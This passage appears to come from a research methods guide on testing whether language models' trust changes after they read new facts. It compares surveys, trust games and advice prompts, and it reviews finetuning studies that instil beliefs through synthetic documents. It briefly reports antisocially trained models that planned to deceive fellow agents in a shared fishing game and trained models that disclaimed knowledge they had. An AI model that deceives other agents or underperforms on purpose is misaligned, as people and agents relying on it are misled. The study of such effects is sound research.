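One possible cause is memorisation. A model that has memorised WVS results may repeat a familiar answer to Q57 but use the wallet report when a question is new to it. Researchers can test this with several trust questions that have never appeared online. If the answers to those questions shift much more than the answers to Q57, memorisation is a likely reason, provided the new questions aren't more closely related to the changed fact. Behavioural tasks have the same weakness, because a model may also have memorised the decades-old trust game and the textbook prediction that a selfish sender passes nothing.

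Developers also train models to respond in particular ways when asked for their opinions. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 WVS questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, five times each. The model refused in 14.9% of cases when the prompt said that it was completing a survey and should choose the option that best represented its view, and in 44.4% when the prompt contained only the question. Its answers to the 33 questions it answered under both prompts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. This correlation doesn't show how the model would have answered the questions it refused, many of which concerned religion or tolerance of various groups as neighbours.

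The survey prompt left little room to detect a shift, because 40 of the 47 questions with more than one valid reply produced the same answer in all five runs, often at the very end of the scale. Asking for advice can be more informative in such cases. Pourdavood rewrote every question as a personal dilemma. For example, the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son had just come out. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated each piece of advice on the original WVS scale, and its ratings of 40 replies closely matched those of a human coder.

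Adding a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" left the coded position unchanged in 75% of 545 combinations of question and country. A country's name gives little reason to change one's mind about what is justifiable, so this doesn't count as failing a fact test. None of the questions concerned social trust. But the method suits a trust test well because it puts survey answers and advice on the same scale, so a researcher can compare their shifts question by question.

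Instruments can also be about different people. Q57 is about most people, a trust game is about one partner, and advice is usually about the people around the user. A report on wallets in ten cities is better evidence about a stranger in one of those cities than about "another player" in a game.

Response scales are another cause. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open-weight models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote the reactions as someone would who held one of six beliefs about themselves: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. A questionnaire developed by clinicians then offered six replies to each of 96 situations, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the reply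 matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when they chose it about 17% of the time.

Established rating scales for self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy did not separate the beliefs nearly as well. Negative beliefs generally worsened the scores, but in Llama-3.1-8B none of the three belief pairs had its largest effect on the matching scale. When the researchers read the answers to the same scales with a likelihood-based method, two of the three pairs did. Anyone who used only the first method might have concluded that the training had merely made the model's answers more negative overall.

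In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the forced-choice shift was a greater tendency to produce certain sentences in any situation. When the researchers measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something." and subtracted that from its score, the shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. The same check is worth making on Q57 when a researcher has finetuned a model and reads the option probabilities, because the training may have made "most people can be trusted" more likely after any prompt.

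Wu and colleagues also used a trust game, in which models trained on the "worthless" belief sent 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points less of their money than models trained on "worthy", or about 30 cents out of $10. The researchers had expected the largest difference between "unlovable" and "lovable", but the "unlovable" models sent between 3.8 points less and 0.1 points more. A separate measure of how badly the models expected others to treat them rose by 8 to 15 points, which would suggest a much greater loss of trust than the game did.

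The training had large effects on other behaviour. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones. The effect in the trust game may be small because a belief about oneself has little bearing on whether a stranger will return money.

Format can also distort comparisons between attitudes within one study. In Wang's prompts, the three trust items labeled both ends of the scale in words, while the other 39 gave only a range of digits. A difference between trust and other attitudes could therefore come partly from the labels.

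### Four accounts of AI users

Kumar and colleagues began with 1,625 scenarios based on public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use AI. Each scenario combined a field, a type of user and a task, such as a researcher using an assistant to review the literature. A language model wrote four versions of each document with the same outline, names and genre. Each version gave users a different main motive: helping others (prosocial), exploiting others (antisocial), advancing legitimate goals of their own, or just finishing the task. In the antisocial version of the literature-review example, researchers leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

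The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to train separate copies of Qwen3-32B on the four sets. Each set had 12,358 documents, and they did three training runs per set.

They measured generalized trust with a six-item scale that Toshio and Midori Yamagishi published in 1994, asking once about people and once about AI users. They also gave the models the Primals Inventory, 99 statements about what the world is like. Prosocial training raised scores on the inventory's "Good" and "Safe" scales and antisocial training lowered them, so the training documents affected much broader beliefs than the one they stated.

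The trust game followed the original rules, except that only the model started with money ($10). In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model how much it expected back if it sent the full $10. The table compares the original model with the average of the three antisocial copies, in games where they knew nothing about their partner's past behaviour.

| Measure | Original model | After antisocial training |
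|---|---|---|
| Trust in people (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 1.67 |
| Trust in AI users (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| Expected return on $10 from a person | $11.30 | $9.73 |
| Expected return on $10 from an AI user | $10.60 | $7.04 |
| Sent to a person | $1.54 | $3.47 |
| Sent to an AI user | $0.42 | $3.01 |
| Given to a person who can return nothing | $0.00 | $3.02 |

On the questionnaire, the antisocial copies' trust in people fell sharply, and their trust in AI users fell to the lowest possible score. The returns they expected also fell. Yet they sent more money than the original model did, both to people and to the AI users whom their training documents had described as exploitative.

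The $1.93 increase for people could be due to chance, because the three antisocial runs varied so much that the $3.47 has a standard error of $1.22. In another set of game prompts, the antisocial copies sent only $0.60 more than the original model ($4.10 versus $3.50). The increase for AI users is much clearer, with a standard error of $0.33 on the $3.01.

Generosity may explain part of the conflict. In the last row of the table, the partner can't send anything back, so a transfer there is a gift and involves no trust. Subtracting the gift from the amount sent to a person in the ordinary game leaves $1.54 for the original model and $0.45 for the antisocial copies. That drop would agree with the questionnaire results, but the gift has a standard error of $2.29, and the two tasks used different sets of prompts. The subtraction also fails for models trained on a second antisocial set, which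 left out most descriptions of how AI assistants behave. These models gave $9.39 when the partner couldn't send anything back but only $5.14 in the ordinary game, which would imply a negative amount of trust.

Models with identical trust scores can behave very differently. Models trained on the second set had the same questionnaire scores as those trained on the first, 1.67 for people and 1.00 for AI users. But when an AI user had a record of ten generous exchanges, models trained on the second set sent $7.25, while those trained on the first sent $3.66.

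The choice of baseline matters even more. In the prompts where the original model sent $3.50 and the antisocial copies sent $4.10, the prosocial copies sent $5.50. The prosocial copies, which had read about helpful users, were thus more trusting than the antisocial copies on both instruments. The instruments conflict only when the trained copies are compared with the original model.

Training on documents may have raised transfers regardless of what the documents claimed, though the effect depends on the kind of document. Models trained on texts about misbehaving AI systems also sent more than the original model, while their questionnaire trust in people barely fell, to 3.72. Texts about good luck left transfers almost unchanged, and texts about misfortune reduced them. Whatever its cause, the effect is a strong reason to compare two matched copies with each other, as recommended earlier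 for the wallet documents.

### A partner's record as a changed fact

The researchers also told the models how the partner had behaved in ten earlier exchanges, generously in one version and exploitatively in the other. The game therefore directly tests whether the models' answers respond to changed facts. In a further variation, a random device with the same record determined how much came back, although any money it kept still went to the other player.

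| Model | Who decides the return | Sent after a generous record | Sent after an exploitative record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Person | $6.20 | $3.90 | $2.30 |
| Original | Device | $5.10 | $3.60 | $1.50 |
| Prosocial | Person | $8.60 | $4.30 | $4.30 |
| Prosocial | Device | $8.90 | $5.40 | $3.50 |
| Antisocial | Person | $7.30 | $0.10 | $7.20 |
| Antisocial | Device | $9.00 | $7.20 | $1.80 |

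After a bad record, the antisocial copies sent a person almost nothing (8 cents before rounding) and a device $7.20. Their distrust therefore concerned people's decisions and wasn't a general reluctance to part with money. The contrast doesn't show good judgment, though, because sending $7.20 to a device that rarely pays back is a poor way to earn money. The same training made the models much more sensitive to a person's record but hardly changed their sensitivity to a device's.

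After three exploitative exchanges, both the prosocial and the antisocial copies sent a person nothing. After ten, the antisocial copies sent almost nothing, but the prosocial copies sent $4.30. By the standard of proportion described earlier, the prosocial copies should have sent no more after ten bad exchanges than after three.

Even within the game, copies with similar forecasts transferred different amounts. With a generous AI user as the partner, the prosocial and antisocial copies both expected about $15 back on a $10 transfer, but the antisocial copies sent less than half as much. A model's forecast can therefore show that it has used a fact without showing how it will act on that fact.

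The antisocial copies responded most to a person's record in the trust game but least to a user's record in a different task. In this task, the researchers gave the models requests written with benign, ambiguous or malicious intent, each preceded by five earlier requests from the same fictional user. On ambiguous requests, the other three sets of trained copies were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute negative intent after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. For the antisocial copies, the difference was zero. They already attributed negative intent to 99% of these requests without any history, so an exploitative history could hardly raise the figure, but a helpful history could have lowered it and didn't.

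The researchers also used a fishing game, in which five agents share a lake and the remaining fish double each month up to the lake's capacity. When one antisocial copy joined four copies of the original model, none of 15 groups sustained the fishery for 12 months. With a prosocial copy instead, 14 of 15 did. This fits the questionnaire results, but the game doesn't measure trust alone. The antisocial copies planned to mislead the others in every run, so they may have overfished because they had become exploitative, not because they expected others to cheat.

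### What did not replicate

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model. It also adopted the claims in its training documents, and its scores on the "Good" and "Safe" scales were again higher after prosocial than after antisocial training. This time, the game results were consistent with the questionnaire. With no record of the partner, the antisocial copies sent a person $1.10, the original model $2.30, and the prosocial copies $3.40.

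The antisocial copies of OLMo expected more back on $10 than the prosocial copies did ($13.20 versus $12.60), although the prosocial copies sent about three times as much. With Qwen, the prosocial copies had both expected and sent more.

The device result held only in part on OLMo. After an exploitative record, antisocial OLMo again sent more to a device ($3.50) than to a person ($1.50). But prosocial OLMo sent the device even more ($6.50), whereas with Qwen the antisocial copies had sent it more than the prosocial ones. The results from both models support the finding that antisocial training makes a model treat people worse than devices, but only the Qwen results support the finding that it makes a model more willing than a prosocial one to rely on a bad device.

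A researcher who had tested just one of these models could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about how questionnaire answers relate to decisions in games. Testing a second model is therefore nearly as valuable as using a second instrument. In a smaller comparison, five frontier models all attributed the largest share of AI use to people pursuing their own legitimate goals, but their decisions in the games varied substantially.

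### Stated beliefs and role-play

Researchers sometimes ask a model how a person would behave instead of having it perform the task as that person. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, checked whether the two methods give the same result. They asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. The same models then played the sender in a trust game as 50 different personas. For each trait, the researchers compared the models' predicted ranking of the groups with the groups' ranking by amount sent.

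When the question was about trust in general, the median rank correlation between prediction and play was 0.80 for two of the models and 0.49 for the third. Explaining the game first did not help overall, and the correlation for those two models fell to 0.40. Asking directly for dollar amounts gave correlations of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.00.

These correlations are rough. Some traits have only two values, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and 50 personas leave few players in each group. The models' errors about the size of the effects are more convincing. When predicting dollar amounts, all three models overstated the share of the variation that openness would explain by about 55 percentage points. A model may correctly associate openness with trust and still greatly exaggerate how much openness affects its own role-play.

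The study also placed beliefs in the prompt. Including a model's own stated belief made some models' play more consistent with that belief, but imposing a different belief chosen by the researchers tended to reduce consistency. The models are old and the beliefs concerned groups of personas, so the result may not apply to a current model given text about wallets. The finding is still a good reason to run the behavioural task instead of asking the model to predict the outcome.

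### Whether the instruments measure the same thing

One could argue that a model with conflicting results is not inconsistent, because the instruments measure different things. A questionnaire may measure what the model expects of people in general, while how much money it sends a partner also depends on its generosity, its attitude to risk and its opinion of that partner. A model that lowers its opinion of people could still send money, just as a person might give to a stranger without expecting anything back.

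The human evidence described earlier supports this reply, because people's answers to the standard trust question significantly predicted transfers only when both players started with money. In the game Kumar and colleagues used, as in the Harvard version, only the sender starts with money, so one would expect a weak link between questionnaire answers and transfers in people too.

But the reply can't explain every disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B rated the same beliefs on the same scales, so the attitude being measured was the same, yet the conclusion changed with the method of reading the answers. Reversing the options, replacing digits with words or adding a survey instruction shouldn't change what a question measures either, so a result that depends on one of these changes is a measurement error. A disagreement may be real if it comes from changing the target group, the stakes or whether the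 model is asked for a forecast or an action, because the instrument then measures something different.

The reply can also explain away any conflict if a researcher uses it only after seeing the results, so it is much stronger as a prediction. For example, if generosity explains the transfers, they should persist when the recipient can return nothing, and if the model distrusts people's intentions, the results should differ between a person and a device.

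### Choosing instruments and predicting agreement

For a test with the wallet passages, the following procedure covers the main risks:

1. Keep Q57 and add a second questionnaire with different wording and a different scale. The three European Social Survey questions on trust, fairness and helpfulness are a good choice, and so is the six-item Yamagishi scale.
2. Write an indirect question that doesn't mention trust. For example, a user plans to sell eggs from an unattended table with a cash box in one of the ten cities, and asks whether this is a good idea.
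3. Add a behavioural task in which misplaced trust has a cost. A trust game works if it comes with a version in which nothing can come back and another in which a device decides. A less familiar task is to have the model process 20 invoices from unknown suppliers, with the option to check each one before paying.
4. Give each instrument a positive control, which is a fact that should change the answer if anything does. For the invoices, it could be that earlier invoices from these suppliers were all correct or mostly false.
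5. Before collecting data, write down the expected direction on each instrument, the smallest shift that counts, and any disagreement that seems likely and why.
6. Report the result on every instrument, including those that did not move.

The shifts don't have to be equally large for the instruments to agree. A reasonable rule is that each instrument's shift, minus the shift from the seabird story, should be in the predicted direction and larger than that instrument's noise floor. The table shows invented results.

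| Instrument | Predicted change after the encouraging report | Noise floor | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q57, share of trusting answers | Increase | 0.07 | +0.12 |
| Helpfulness question, 0 to 10 | Increase | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Egg stall, share of replies in favour | Increase | 0.08 | +0.15 |
| Invoices paid without checking, out of 20 | Increase | 0.8 | +0.1 |

The questionnaire and advice results may agree while the model checks almost as many invoices as before. In the positive control, the model learns about the suppliers' own past invoices. If this changes the number of unchecked payments by six, the task can detect trust, and the wallet report had little or no effect on invoice checking. If it changes nothing, perhaps because the model always checks invoices, the task can't show whether the report affected the model's trust.

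Agreement between two questionnaires can also mislead, because the model may give a positive answer to anything that looks like a survey. The self-correlation distance described earlier can help detect such repetition. The egg stall and the invoices are more independent checks because they don't look like surveys.

Instruments will often appear to disagree by chance alone. If a fact has a real effect on all four instruments and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all four tests detect it is only 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, assuming their errors are independent. Raising the power of each test to 95% increases this to 0.81, but requires about 65% more answers per test.

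A significant shift on one instrument and a non-significant shift on another also don't show that the two shifts differ. Suppose the shift is 0.12 on Q57 and 0.03 on the egg stall, each with a standard error of 0.044. The difference of 0.09 has a standard error of √(0.044² + 0.044²) ≈ 0.062, so it could easily be due to chance. The researcher should test that difference directly before saying the result is specific to one instrument.

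If the disagreement holds up, it belongs in the main result, for example as "The report raised the model's trust on two questionnaires and made its advice more trusting, but did not measurably change how many invoices it checked." This is more useful than an average of the four scores, because a reader who wants to use the model for payments can see which of the findings applies to them.
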